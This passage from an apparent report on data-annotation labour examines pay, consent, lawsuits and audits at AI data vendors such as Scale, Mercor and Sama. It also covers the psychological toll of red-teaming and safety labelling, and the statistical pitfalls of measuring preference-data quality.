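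The paper doesn't quote the consent wording. It mentions consent only for training, so readers can't tell whether the annotators also agreed to have their written explanations published. At Scale, "consent" may have meant little more than accepting the platform's terms, as it apparently did in the company's reply to noyb.

Readers also can't tell whether all annotators were paid for judgments that Nvidia discarded. Nvidia removed every comparison for which any annotator said neither answer was valid. For each remaining comparison, it kept the three judgments that agreed most closely. Translated paid its annotators for all completed work, which should include discarded judgments. Wang and colleagues describe a process for pay disputes at Scale but don't say whether Scale also paid for all completed work.

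Nvidia has still published far more about its annotators than the large laboratories have about theirs. One more page with the consent notice and the effective hourly pay in each main country would have filled most of the gaps.

### What workers report

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* gives some of the figures that vendors leave out. The Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 in depth. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $435 a week, or $22,620 a year if they work all 52 weeks. A quarter of the respondents relied on public assistance, and only 23 per cent had health insurance from their employer.

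Two-thirds of them also spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks to appear, and 26 per cent spent more than eight. Only 30 per cent said they were paid when there were no tasks. For someone with median pay and hours, three unpaid hours a week reduce effective hourly pay to $13.59, and eight reduce it to $11.76.

A union and a campaign group have an interest in these results, and dissatisfied workers may have been more willing to answer. The respondents also included people who rate search results, so the median isn't a reliable estimate for alignment data alone. The finding on waiting is harder to dismiss because vendors could easily check it against their own records. In addition, 87 per cent of respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they had too little training, which buyers have a selfish reason to look into.

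*You Could Be Next* draws on interviews with more than 30 workers, most of whom used pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. Nearly all reported that as projects continued, demands rose, time limits shrank and pay fell. Katya's third project with Mercor closely resembled her first but paid $8 an hour less and required harder tasks in the same time. Chris, who had lost his television work to ChatGPT, switched off the time-tracking software while he read instructions to appear faster. When he passed the target time for a task, he switched it off again and finished the work for free.

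Time pressure also damages the data. One retail specialist had to write requests that a model would fail to answer. Her target time fell from eight hours a task to five and then to three and a half. She turned off the tracker and asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot for help, which her vendor forbade. A buyer who pays for human expertise but cuts the time allowed may receive data written by a model.

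The biggest pay cut in the article began in November 2025, when Mercor ended a project on which about 5,000 workers had been tagging Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour. Mercor had told them the work would last until the end of the year. It then invited them to a new project at $16 an hour, which turned out to be the same job. The new rate was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A supervisor wrote that Mercor wouldn't actively hire in those states but that people already on the project could continue at $16. Video tagging isn't alignment data, but Mercor sells alignment data too, and a buyer who relied on an assurance from its head office wouldn't have learned about the supervisor's message.

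Work also often ends suddenly at other vendors. Screenwriter Ruth Fowler writes in Longreads (2026) that she won and lost work on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. *You Could Be Next* reports that workers on Surge AI's platform may log in one morning and find no tasks. One man, who had been teaching voice models to respond with suitable emotion, found that the support button had stopped working too.

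Mercor replied that this is contract work, which can "extend, pause, or end at any time" as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. In response to Fowler's account, it said it tries to give as much notice as it can. This is partly fair, because vendors often get little warning themselves. A senior employee at one large data company said that laboratories withhold information from vendors, who then withhold it from workers. But clients' changing needs don't explain why the same job paid 24 per cent less under a new name.

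These interviews can't show how common such treatment is among the roughly 30,000 professionals who, by Mercor's count, work on its platform each week. Some people do well, including a playwright who was making $10,000 a month. Several workers praised the pay and the human supervisors they had when they first joined Mercor, so a good report from a vendor's first year may not reflect how it treats workers two years later.

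### What an outside rating can change

Fairwork, a project at the Oxford Internet Institute, rates companies on pay, conditions, contracts, management and workers' representation. Each of the five principles carries two points, and a company can earn the second only if it has earned the first. The researchers read contracts and policies, question managers and then ask workers whether the company follows its policies. They award a point only on clear evidence, so a company may miss a point for lack of evidence rather than a proven failing.

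*Fairwork AI Ratings 2024/5* (Alyanak, Brittain and colleagues, 2025) used this method on Humans in the Loop, a Bulgarian company that gives data work to refugees and people living in conflict zones. It hires some of them directly and reaches the rest, most of them in Syria, through charities and small businesses. An average of 125 people worked on its projects each quarter. Nineteen answered Fairwork's survey, and six gave long interviews. The company labels data for uses such as medicine and mapping and doesn't specialise in chatbot answers, but larger vendors that use subcontractors have the same difficulty overseeing them.

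Humans in the Loop had a minimum rate of €4 an hour, but some workers received much less because bank fees, currency conversion and taxes reduced the payments before they arrived. One worker who was due about €4.23 got about €3. Late in 2024, the company asked workers for the first time how much they had received, and found losses of up to 40 per cent. The company couldn't have seen this in its own payment records, because the full amount had left its account.

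The company raised its minimum to €5 in March 2025. Its partner organisations can now deduct no more than 10 per cent of a worker's earnings for fees, which would leave at least €4.50 before any tax. The partners receive a separate payment worth 20 per cent of the project's cost, so they have less reason to take a share of the wages. Every quarter, the company asks at least a tenth of its workers how much they received.

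These were among 14 changes the company made during the study, and it scored six out of ten. It earned both points for pay but lost one for conditions because its freelancers have no paid sick leave. The score partly reflects promises, since several of the changes were only months old when the research ended in May 2025. The sample was also small, and the company sent out the invitation to take part, although Fairwork did not give it the survey link.

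The study still shows that a well-meaning company can have a serious pay problem, and that an outsider can find it and get it fixed within a year. Alyanak and colleagues identified 116 data-work companies, 19 of which described themselves as ethical or socially beneficial outsourcers. The researchers cite earlier work suggesting that such language can hide poor pay and intrusive monitoring.

Humans in the Loop opened its records to Fairwork, but other vendors can refuse. Fairwork can then use only public documents and whatever workers are willing to tell it. A buyer, however, can make access a condition of the contract.

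### Advertised rates and actual earnings

Specialists can apparently earn far more than these workers. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing a Bloomberg report, lists rates advertised in October for several professions. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) mentions rates of $150 an hour or more, and Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) gives a higher figure in its headline.

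| Hourly rate | Work | What the figure is | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to $400 | civil rights lawyers | advertisement | PYMNTS |
| $170 | condensed-matter physicists | advertisement | PYMNTS |
| up to $120 | software engineers | advertisement | PYMNTS |
| from $45 | copywriters | advertisement | *You Could Be Next* |
| $21, then $16 | tagging videos for Meta | rate on the project | *You Could Be Next* |
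| $15 | data workers in the United States | median reported by 160 workers | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| at least €5 | data labelling, mostly in Syria | company minimum, before deductions | Alyanak and colleagues |

An advertisement gives the hourly rate but not the number of hours available. Moneywise's *'Workers are treated like cattle'*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Mercor pays its contractors more than $2 million a day, or about $14 million a week. Divided among the 30,000 professionals who work on the platform each week, that averages roughly $470 each, not much more than the $435 that the median worker in the union's survey earned. A contractor would earn $470 in about 70 minutes at $400 an hour, or in a little over ten hours at $45 an hour.

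This estimate is rough, because the two figures may come from different months and an average hides wide differences. Many doctors and lawyers probably want only an hour or two of work a week on top of their main job. Even so, very few people can be earning the headline rates full-time, or Mercor would be paying out many times more each day.

The advertised rate also leaves out the unpaid time workers spend looking for jobs or without work after a project ends. Katya applied for dozens of jobs and got three, which was typical. Annotators can lose a job because they did it well. One worker with a master's degree in linguistics used to submit three or four rubrics a week, each for a question the model couldn't answer. By late 2025 the models had improved so much that he was lucky to manage one. The project ended, and he had been out of work for five months when he spoke to the reporter.

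A vendor that pays specialists well may still treat other workers badly. Under the same contract, a laboratory can pay a lawyer $400 an hour for difficult legal comparisons and other people $15 an hour for general judgments. Buyers should therefore ask for pay by country and type of task, since a project-wide average would hide the lowest rates. They may also have alternatives to vendors for some expert work. PYMNTS reports that experts now make up 30 per cent of participants on Prolific, where researchers can set the pay themselves.

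### The misclassification suits

The $16 rate was lawful in California only if Mercor's workers really were independent contractors. California's ABC test presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves that it doesn't control the work, the work falls outside its usual business, and the worker runs an independent business. A data vendor would struggle most with the second condition, because producing data is its business. Annotators have brought several cases on this basis.

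The case against Scale AI has progressed furthest. *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, an article by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents employees, reports that former annotator Steve McKinney sued in San Francisco in December 2024. McKinney alleged that Scale took periodic screenshots of annotators' computers, docked their pay when tasks ran over its time estimates and moved them to lower-paid projects without notice. Scale disputed the claims and denied liability but agreed to settle for $12.5 million.

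The fund covers people who worked for Scale or Smart Ecosystem, or through HireArt, while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026. King & Siegel says the court has given preliminary approval. A judge must normally approve such a deal again before workers receive any money.

The settlement leaves open whether Scale's annotators were employees. The Verge's *Feeding the machine* gives Scale's reported revenue for 2024 as $870 million, so the settlement fund equals about 1.4 per cent of that. A payment that small is unlikely to persuade a vendor to hire thousands of annotators as staff, though similar claims in other states might.

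Scale began annotating HelpSteer3-Preference in August 2024, and Nvidia released the data the following March, so the settlement would probably cover any Scale annotators who worked on it in California. Although this doesn't show that Scale underpaid them, it does show why a buyer shouldn't rely on a vendor's description of its own pay policy, even one that cites a respected method for calculating living wages.

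Surge AI faces similar accusations. Clarkson Law Firm's *AI Taskers and Trainers* describes a suit the firm filed for the workers in San Francisco in May 2025, seeking unpaid minimum wages, overtime, pay for training time and expenses. It mentions no ruling or settlement, so the claims remain allegations.

Mercor faces several lawsuits besides those over its data breach. *You Could Be Next* counted three class actions in six months, all alleging that the company controlled its contractors so closely that they were really employees. In one, a man alleges that he learned only after accepting a project that he had to record himself reading sexually explicit scripts or risk losing his access to work. Another suit, White v. Mercor, began in a federal court in Texas on 8 May 2026. *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit* (Morse, 2026) reports that Mercor asked the judge in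 June to send the case to arbitration. If the judge agrees, Mercor's customers may never learn the result.

Glenn Danas, a partner at Clarkson, says such cases are also limited because a data vendor that loses in California can recruit somewhere else. By contrast, a city or state can regulate Uber because its drivers have to be in the city where they work. Buyers can keep vendors from avoiding worker protections this way by demanding the same protections wherever the annotators live.

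### How a buyer can audit a vendor

An audit has to begin with the contract, because a vendor has no obligation to show its records to a customer who forgot to ask for them. Before signing, the buyer should read the annotators' contract and consent notice and get a list of every company that will recruit or manage them. It should then add the pay terms set out earlier, along with three clauses that respond to the problems above:

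- Whenever the buyer changes the instructions, the vendor times the new task, and both sides adjust the price before work resumes.
- Annotators may discuss their pay and conditions with one another, the auditor, a union or a regulator, whatever else they must keep confidential.
- Each subcontractor accepts the same audit and receives its fee separately from the annotators' wages.

Workers at Mercor were so afraid of breaking their confidentiality agreements that they invented code names for projects that already had code names. An annotator that afraid is unlikely to answer an auditor's questions without written permission.

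Every quarter, the vendor should send pay records to an auditor who works for neither the vendor nor the buyer. The file would have one row for each annotator, with a code in place of a name so that another breach like Mercor's wouldn't expose anyone's identity. Each row would list country, completed tasks, paid hours, recorded waiting and training time, total pay and any pay withheld. The auditor could then compare each person's effective hourly pay with the floor. The auditor needs individual records because an average can hide underpayment. If nine annotators earn $20 an hour and one earns $6, the average is $18.60.

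Accurate pay records can still mislead. Chris's records would have shown fewer hours than he worked, because he had stopped the clock himself. The payment records at Humans in the Loop showed money that never reached the workers. The auditor needs to contact a random sample of annotators directly, pay them for their time and promise that the vendor won't see individual answers. The auditor should ask how much money they received last month and how many hours they really worked. Other questions should cover whether they knew what the data was for, whether anyone had told them it might become public, and whether they could refuse screen monitoring, one of the issues in the complaints against Outlier.

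The sample has to be large enough to find problems. Humans in the Loop's rule of sampling one worker in ten means about 13 people in an average quarter. If six of its 125 workers had been underpaid, a random sample of 13 would include at least one of them only about half the time. If a problem affects one worker in twenty on a large project, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one affected worker (1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95). But a single sample of 60 from all 6,400 of Nvidia's annotators would probably have included no one from Kenya, so the auditor should draw separate samples for the countries and subcontractors where underpayment is most likely.

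When the auditor finds underpayment, the vendor should pay annotators what they are owed within a fixed period. Cancelling the contract should be a last resort, because annotators would then lose their income for reporting the problem. The auditor can also check whether people who answered the survey later received fewer tasks than people who didn't.

The buyer should publish the results with the dataset or, if the data stays private, with the model's documentation. The results should include the consent notice, the names of the vendors and subcontractors, effective hourly pay by country, the survey's response rate, and any violations and what the vendor did about them. The buyer can combine countries with few annotators so that no figure describes fewer than ten people. Vendors already advertise many of their rates, though they may still object that rivals would learn them. Lambert notes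 that contracts often restrict the release of the data itself, so the buyer has to secure the right to publish audit results before it signs.

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups, published guidelines in 2022 for buyers hiring data workers. They recommend paying more than the local living wage, running a pilot, choosing workers who suit the task, testing the instructions and keeping regular channels of communication open. DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, worked with the Partnership to put the guidelines into practice internally. The guidelines set much the same pay floor as the standard proposed here. If a task takes 15 minutes instead of the expected ten, a team would probably discover this during the pilot.

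These steps mostly help a team design a project well, but the worst problems at Mercor and Humans in the Loop were discovered after work had begun. An audit also checks what happens later, including what annotators receive and whether subcontractors keep to the terms. It also gives outsiders something to examine. Chalkidis found that Google's public documents refer to industry guidance on responsible sourcing, but such a reference doesn't show what anyone earned.

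Large laboratories could require their vendors to undergo an audit like this immediately, but smaller buyers would need to act together. Several universities that use the same vendor could agree on one set of contract clauses, share the cost of an auditor and accept a single quarterly report. This would also save the vendor from answering the same questions for each university.

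## Collecting red-teaming data without harming the people who make it

Red-teaming data is the hardest alignment data to collect fairly, because somebody has to write or read violent, sexual or hateful material. Pay records won't show an auditor whether the work gave annotators nightmares. A general consent form signed on joining a platform doesn't prepare anyone for this material. The form may mention "sensitive content", which could mean a rude joke or a detailed account of child abuse. Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Complex Ethical Challenges of Data Annotation* (2024) describes a case from Turkopticon, a non-profit run by Mechanical Turk workers, in which a worker unexpectedly had to classify images of suicide. Such tasks are sometimes the best paid on offer, so people who depend on this income may feel unable to refuse them.

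### Why writing attacks differs from reading them

In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that red-teaming carries a risk that content moderation doesn't. Moderators look at harmful material that already exists, while red-teamers pretend to be someone who wants such material, work out how to get it from the model, record the result and start again.

Some of the evidence comes from situations much more extreme than red-teaming. Soldiers who had killed, for example, showed more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than others with similar exposure to violence. A virtual-reality version of Milgram's obedience experiment is closer. Participants gave electric shocks to a simulated learner and showed physical signs of stress, although they knew she wasn't real. The reaction was weaker but still measurable when she appeared only as text.

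That experiment measured only short-term stress. The evidence for longer effects comes from interviews and press accounts, in which red-teamers describe guilt, poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness. In one study that Pendse and colleagues cite, the better people were at the work, the worse they felt about themselves. These accounts show that some people suffer, but they can't be used to estimate how many.

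Red-teaming can also be easier to bear than moderation because the annotator decides what to type. The student researchers at Stanford HAI suggest red-teaming may give workers more agency. Workers lose that advantage if a supervisor assigns the topic.

### Sama's work for OpenAI

The best-known case of harm involved labelling text for a safety filter, not red-teaming. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation, reports that OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of passages to the outsourcing company Sama in November 2021. Sama's workers in Kenya labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used the labels to help build a detector for such text, and the detector later became part of ChatGPT.

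About three dozen people did the work, in one team for each subject. OpenAI signed three contracts worth about $200,000 and agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. Junior labellers earned $1.32 to $1.44 an hour after tax, and senior ones up to $2. Sama put the range at $1.46 to $3.74 and said the $12.50 also had to cover infrastructure, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders.

The junior labellers' basic pay was $170 a month, and they received about $70 (41 per cent) more because the material was explicit. Over 21 nine-hour shifts, that supplement comes to about 37 cents an hour, or 3 per cent of the hourly price OpenAI paid.

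Workers and management also disagreed about the workload. Three employees told Perrigo that they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, which leaves two to four minutes for each. Sama said the number was 70, or nearly eight minutes each. All four employees whom Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read. They were entitled to counselling but said that the sessions didn't help and that they were rare because managers wanted more output. Sama replied that workers could see licensed therapists at any time, alone or in groups. Four interviews can't show what the whole team experienced, though Perrigo also examined payslips and hundreds of pages of internal documents.

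OpenAI said it had understood that Sama offered workers one-to-one counselling, limited their exposure to explicit content and let them opt out without penalty. Those would have been sensible protections, but OpenAI also said that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health. The workers described the job quite differently, and an audit that interviewed them would have revealed this.

In February 2022, Sama began collecting sexual and violent images for a separate OpenAI project. According to a billing document, some of the 1,400 images in the first batch were classed as child sexual abuse. OpenAI said that it had never meant to collect such images, that there had been a miscommunication and that it hadn't opened them. Within weeks, Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early. Employees told Perrigo that managers attributed the cancellation to an earlier TIME article about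 Sama's moderators for Facebook. Columbia Journalism Review credits that article with leading to a lawsuit against Facebook in Kenya and a successful vote to unionise.

The labellers' exposure ended, but most of them moved to lower-paid projects without the $70 supplement, and the rest lost their jobs. One recalled telling managers that the work "was a way to provide for our families". In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop all work with sensitive content, including a Facebook contract that had supported about 200 jobs in Nairobi.

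### Newer claims of psychological harm

This kind of work continued in Kenya after Sama's departure. For *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, an October 2025 report by the news agency AFP, Rojas interviewed Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of the Data Labelers Association, a Nairobi group with about 800 members. Kanyugi described labellers outlining wounds in photographs of dead bodies and said they received no mental health support. The association wants a code of conduct that guarantees breaks and psychological support. In March 2026, Koebler's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* still described Kenyans as the underpaid labour behind AI training and moderation.

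In *Schuster v. Scale AI*, a California lawsuit more directly about red-teaming, contractors allege that they had to talk with a chatbot, sometimes for hours, about subjects such as suicide, violence and child sexual assault. They say that they developed depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder, and that Scale gave them too little warning and support. According to Epstein Becker Green, a law firm that advises employers, they are suing for negligence and under California's Unfair Competition Law. One of their claims is for "moral injury", the lasting distress of acting against one's values. This claim fits Pendse and colleagues' account of what distinguishes red-teaming.

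The contractors sued over disturbing prompts in January 2025, and the case was still pending when Epstein Becker Green wrote about it that year, so their allegations are untested. Scale's misclassification settlement doesn't resolve them, since King & Siegel describe this suit as a separate case.

Scale told AFP it always warns workers about sensitive topics, lets them stop a task at any time, and provides mental health resources and an anonymous hotline. Rojas doesn't report whether Scale pays for abandoned tasks, and workers are much less free to stop if it doesn't. Anthropic said it requires its subcontractors to follow wellbeing rules for sensitive work and to pay labellers at least $16 an hour. That is about twelve times what Sama's junior labellers took home, but it was below California's minimum wage, as was the $16 rate on Mercor's video project.

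### Anthropic's 2022 study

Anthropic was collecting the red-teaming data that it later released with HH-RLHF in the same months that Sama's workers were labelling text for OpenAI. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) describe the arrangements in unusual detail in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They recruited 324 people in the United States, 307 through Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork, who made 38,961 attempts to get harmful replies from a model.

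Before starting, red-teamers read a specific warning about what they might encounter. They learned that the purpose was to make AI models less harmful and that Anthropic might publish the transcripts without their names. They chose their own topics, and the instructions encouraged them to stay within their own tolerance for risk, so someone who had lost a relative to suicide could avoid that subject.

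Some of the workers also reviewed and tagged other people's transcripts. Reviewers couldn't control what others had written, so they saw a preview of each transcript and could skip it. Ganguli and colleagues considered this the riskier task and gave it only to the Upwork group, who could talk to the researchers and one another daily in a shared chat channel.

Workers on Mechanical Turk earned $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations. At two sets an hour, they made $15 to $19 an hour, when California's minimum wage was $15. With Berg's allowance for unpaid time, the lower rate falls to about $11.54. Upwork workers earned at least $20 an hour. Safety professionals had advised the researchers to pay for time instead of output, because quotas add to the stress of the material, but the researchers managed to do so only for the review task.

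After working, reviewers rated their feelings from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). Ratings averaged 0.31 for "upset" and 0.24 for "ashamed", against 1.73 for "attentive", and several reviewers wrote that they enjoyed the work. This is encouraging but weak evidence. The averages come from 49 responses by 15 people, who belonged to the better-paid and better-supported group. Anyone who found the work unbearable could have left without answering, and the survey covered only the tasks people had just completed, so it didn't measure later effects such as poor sleep six months on.

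The study's protections also had gaps. The ethical review was informal and internal. Contributors could contact the researchers with concerns, but Ganguli and colleagues describe no specific way to withdraw consent. They recommended breaks and personal time limits but did not enforce them. About 50 people made 80 per cent of the attacks, an average of more than 600 conversations each, so the heaviest exposure fell on a small group.

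### What newer collections add

*Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence on counselling. Google DeepMind and its academic partners worked with four universities in Ghana, Nigeria and India, where 524 people collected about 26,000 harmful results from image generators. The organisers warned participants about distressing images, gave them practical advice and told them before recruitment and again at the start that they could drop out without consequences.

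Only the university in Punjab had a budget for a counsellor, and about 39 per cent of its students used the service. With so many using it there, it's hard to assume that nobody at the other three sites needed it, though this doesn't prove that the images had harmed the students or that counselling helped.

The pay is harder to assess because Rastogi and colleagues don't report the hours. The contracts provided an average of $120–150 per participant or supervisor over 12 weeks, or $10–12.50 a week. The Indian universities set weekly quotas, while those in Ghana and Nigeria paid by the prompt. Either arrangement discourages participants from skipping upsetting tasks. Faculty members supervised the students and checked their submissions, so some students may have hesitated to leave even though the rules allowed it.

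Exposure to offensive text can vary widely between labeling studies. For *ModelCitizens* (2025), annotators read warnings, received a guide to mental health resources and worked for 25 to 28 minutes at a minimum of $16 an hour. For *Directed Social Regard* (2026), four temporary workers signed a consent form and then annotated potentially toxic text for about 20 hours a week over eight weeks, at $15 an hour. People can judge from a warning roughly what half an hour of this work will involve, but not 160 hours, so long projects have to ask for consent again during the work.

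The people who best understand an insult may also be the ones it hurts most. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), participants recruited through Prolific annotated potentially hateful posts and discussed their own backgrounds, and several disclosed discrimination or religious hostility. The researchers paid CAD 15–20 an hour, let people withdraw at any point, capped the length of these conversations and ended them with a step for winding down. They also said that anyone using the method at scale should treat emotional labour as a burden on workers.

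### A procedure for disturbing tasks

Suppose a developer wants red-teaming data about self-harm. It could write the following steps into its contract with a vendor or follow them itself:

1. Before each task, annotators see the topic, how graphic the material may be, and whether they will read, write or play a role. They choose each topic separately and can change their minds every day.
2. Annotators can skip a task or stop halfway without giving a reason. They receive full pay for the time they had set aside, and can switch to ordinary work at the same base rate. Skips don't affect quality scores or future invitations.
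3. The software closes disturbing tasks after two hours a day, even if the annotator wants to continue.
4. Every hour includes ten minutes of paid break, and every session ends with paid time to talk to colleagues or do something unrelated.
5. An independent counsellor is available during paid hours and for at least six months after the contract ends, whoever ended it. The counsellor tells the vendor nothing about individuals.
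6. Annotators receive a risk supplement for each hour of disturbing work, not for each successful attack, on top of a base rate that already meets the pay floor.

The contract should also exclude all illegal images, because an annotator's consent can't make them lawful. The clause that lets annotators discuss their working conditions should expressly cover the work's psychological effects. Pendse and colleagues think many existing confidentiality agreements may already allow annotators to discuss these effects.

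| Step | Who has tried it | Evidence that it protects people |
|---|---|---|
| Warning and choice of topic | Ganguli and colleagues | low distress in a small survey, with no comparison group |
| Preview and skip | Ganguli and colleagues, for reviewers | no separate test |
| Limit on exposure | *Activating the Annotator*, for personal conversations | moderators who see more disturbing content report more distress, but no study sets a safe limit |
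| Paid breaks and debriefing | actors debrief after difficult roles | an analogy, with no test on red-teamers |
| Counselling during the work | Rastogi and colleagues, at one of four sites | high use, but no measurement of results |
| Counselling after the contract | none of these projects | none |
| Risk supplement | Sama | none; it compensates for harm but doesn't prevent it |

The two-hour limit is therefore a cautious guess. It would also mean that the 324 hours of labelling a day that 36 people provide on nine-hour shifts would need 162 people. The limit would reduce the total harm if later hours do more damage than early ones, but if harm rises in proportion to exposure, it would spread the same total over more people. Pendse and colleagues' sources don't show which is true, but people exposed for two hours a day probably have a better chance to recover, and fewer of them depend on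 the worst material for their whole income.

A developer can keep the risk supplement from pressuring people into disturbing tasks by guaranteeing ordinary work at a decent base rate, so that an annotator who declines loses only the supplement. The base rate has to come first because losing a supplement can hurt workers whose pay is low. This happened to Sama's labellers, whose supplement was large relative to their very low pay.

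### Could strain change the data itself?

Protecting annotators may also make the data more accurate. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that prolonged strain may change which answers people prefer. They suspect that distressed annotators favour replies that offer immediate emotional validation over those that move on to advice or professional help. A model trained on those choices would learn the same preference.

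Their argument starts from a simple average. Let p be the probability that unstrained annotators prefer answer A, f the share of judgments that people make under strain, and δ the amount by which strain changes the probability. The dataset then shows a preference of

p + fδ

Suppose that unstrained annotators are evenly divided between two responses, that a fifth of judgments come from strained people, and that strain makes people 15 percentage points more likely to choose one particular response. The recorded preference for that response rises from 50% to 53%. Collecting more judgments under the same conditions doesn't remove the error, because strain always shifts judgments in the same direction. Checking whether annotators agree doesn't reveal it either if they share a schedule, a vendor and upsetting material.

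In the Bradley-Terry model, a preference of 0.53 corresponds to a gap of about 0.12 between the two answers' scores. Reinforcement learning can enlarge the effect. In the ideal case, it multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. The odds rise by about 27 per cent when λ is 0.5 and more than triple when it is 0.1.

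These inputs are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence of such a shift among people who compare model answers. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and nobody has shown that the strain affects preference judgments. If the true δ is close to zero, the bias is also close to zero.

A vendor could use its private records to test whether the same annotators increasingly prefer answers that validate the user as their exposure to disturbing material grows, while controlling for changes in topics, instructions and models. A developer collecting new data could make this test possible by logging how many hours of disturbing work each annotator had done before each judgment, with annotators identified by code instead of name.

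The hypothesis also complicates a common safeguard. Ganguli and colleagues encouraged red-teamers to alternate between harmful and milder tasks, which is sensible for their wellbeing. But if strain carries over, an annotator who moves directly from a task involving abuse to comparing answers for a grieving user could bias ordinary preference data. Until somebody tests this, the milder task should be one with a checkable answer, such as verifying a date. Counselling and exposure limits are justified whatever the result, because harm to annotators matters even if their labels stay accurate.

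### Letting software take the exposure

A developer can avoid much of this exposure by having one model write the attacks and another judge the replies, but some people still have to contribute. Ganguli and colleagues describe an early automated system that started from conversations in which crowdworkers had provoked chatbots, so it still raised the question of what those workers had agreed to. *AutoRed* (2025), a newer automated framework, still used a small amount of human annotation to evaluate its scoring.

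People are most clearly needed to check what the judging model misses. When Rastogi and colleagues ran ShieldGemma 2, an image-safety classifier, on images their participants had flagged as harmful, it rated 55.5 per cent of them safe. This is partly because the classifier looked for violence, sexual content and dangerous content, while participants also flagged stereotypes. But it also passed 85 per cent of the images people had marked as sexually explicit, a category it was supposed to detect. Participants may have applied a stricter standard, and only people can decide which standard is right.

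Recognizing other harms takes local knowledge. Some Nigerian participants flagged a picture of a cat's eye because they associated cats with witchcraft. A developer in California might not think to include that association in a classifier's instructions, so people from the places where a model will be used need to look for new kinds of harm as well as check for known ones.

People don't have to read every conversation. Suppose software produces 40,000 conversations, about as many as Anthropic's workers did, and sorts them into safe and harmful. People could read a random 500 from each group, or 1,000 in total. If 5 per cent of the conversations labelled safe were actually harmful, a sample of 500 would estimate that rate to within about two percentage points. The sample would probably miss a failure that occurs once in a thousand conversations, so the developer would still need some people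 to search for rare, severe problems.

For images, software can also blur the worst details before anyone looks, as Stanford HAI suggests. Text is harder to obscure without hiding what annotators have to judge, but they could read a short, neutral summary first and then decide whether to open the full conversation. If software removes the mild and obvious cases, each hour of the remaining work may be more disturbing. The annotators would need the same choice of topics, daily limit and counselling, even if there were only a dozen of them.

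## Checking quality and what pay, training and source do to it

Paid training, breaks and a living wage cost money, so a buyer will reasonably ask how they affect the data. Developers usually judge the quality of preference data by how closely annotators agree, how often a reward model trained on their choices picks the better of two new answers, and how the final language model behaves. For HelpSteer3-Preference, these measures contradict one another.

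### Agreement, and how filtering inflates it

Two annotators who choose at random between two options will agree about half the time, so raw agreement, such as the 73 per cent among InstructGPT's annotators, is less impressive than it looks. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, and is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance.

For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues had annotators choose one of six ratings, from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. They calculated a weighted kappa, which squares the gap between two ratings so that a reversal counts far more than a difference of degree:

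weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap observed / average squared gap expected by chance)

Suppose the annotators in Nairobi and Manila rate the same six pairs of answers about sleep.

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nairobi | −2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Manila | −2 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The Nairobi and Manila ratings differ by one point on pairs 2 and 5 and match on the other four, so the average squared gap is 2/6, or 0.33. The gap expected by chance comes from comparing every Nairobi rating with every Manila rating, regardless of pair. Those 36 squared gaps average 5, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.33/5, or 0.93.

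Suppose the Manila annotator misreads pair 1 and enters 2 instead of −2. That reversal raises the average squared gap to 3, and kappa falls to 0.40. If the dataset's maker then deletes pair 1 because the annotators disagreed about it, kappa rises back to 0.90, though neither annotator has become more careful.

Before calculating kappa, Nvidia kept only the three closest of each comparison's three to five judgments, and discarded the comparison if those three spanned more than two points. The remaining 40,476 comparisons have a weighted kappa of 0.890, and anything above 0.8 conventionally counts as strong agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute this result to strict recruitment and quality control as well as the filtering.

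The filter alone could have produced most of the 0.890 kappa. If three annotators clicked on the six ratings at random, about 28 per cent of comparisons would pass the two-point rule by chance, and weighted kappa among those would be about 0.8. Nvidia's annotators certainly weren't clicking at random, because reward models learned a good deal from their choices, but the kappa doesn't prove that. The share of comparisons that failed the filter would be better evidence, since about 72 per cent would fail if annotators clicked at random. A buyer should ask for that share and for the kappa before any filtering.

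Even an honestly reported kappa can't detect mistakes that annotators share, such as a bias towards long answers or the suspected effect of strain. It also counts sincere differences of opinion as errors. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, cite an analysis of two preference datasets, MultiPref and Nvidia's earlier HelpSteer2, in which annotators disagreed on more than 30 per cent of examples. Pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements, so a filter that deletes disputed comparisons probably removes more real differences of opinion than mistakes.

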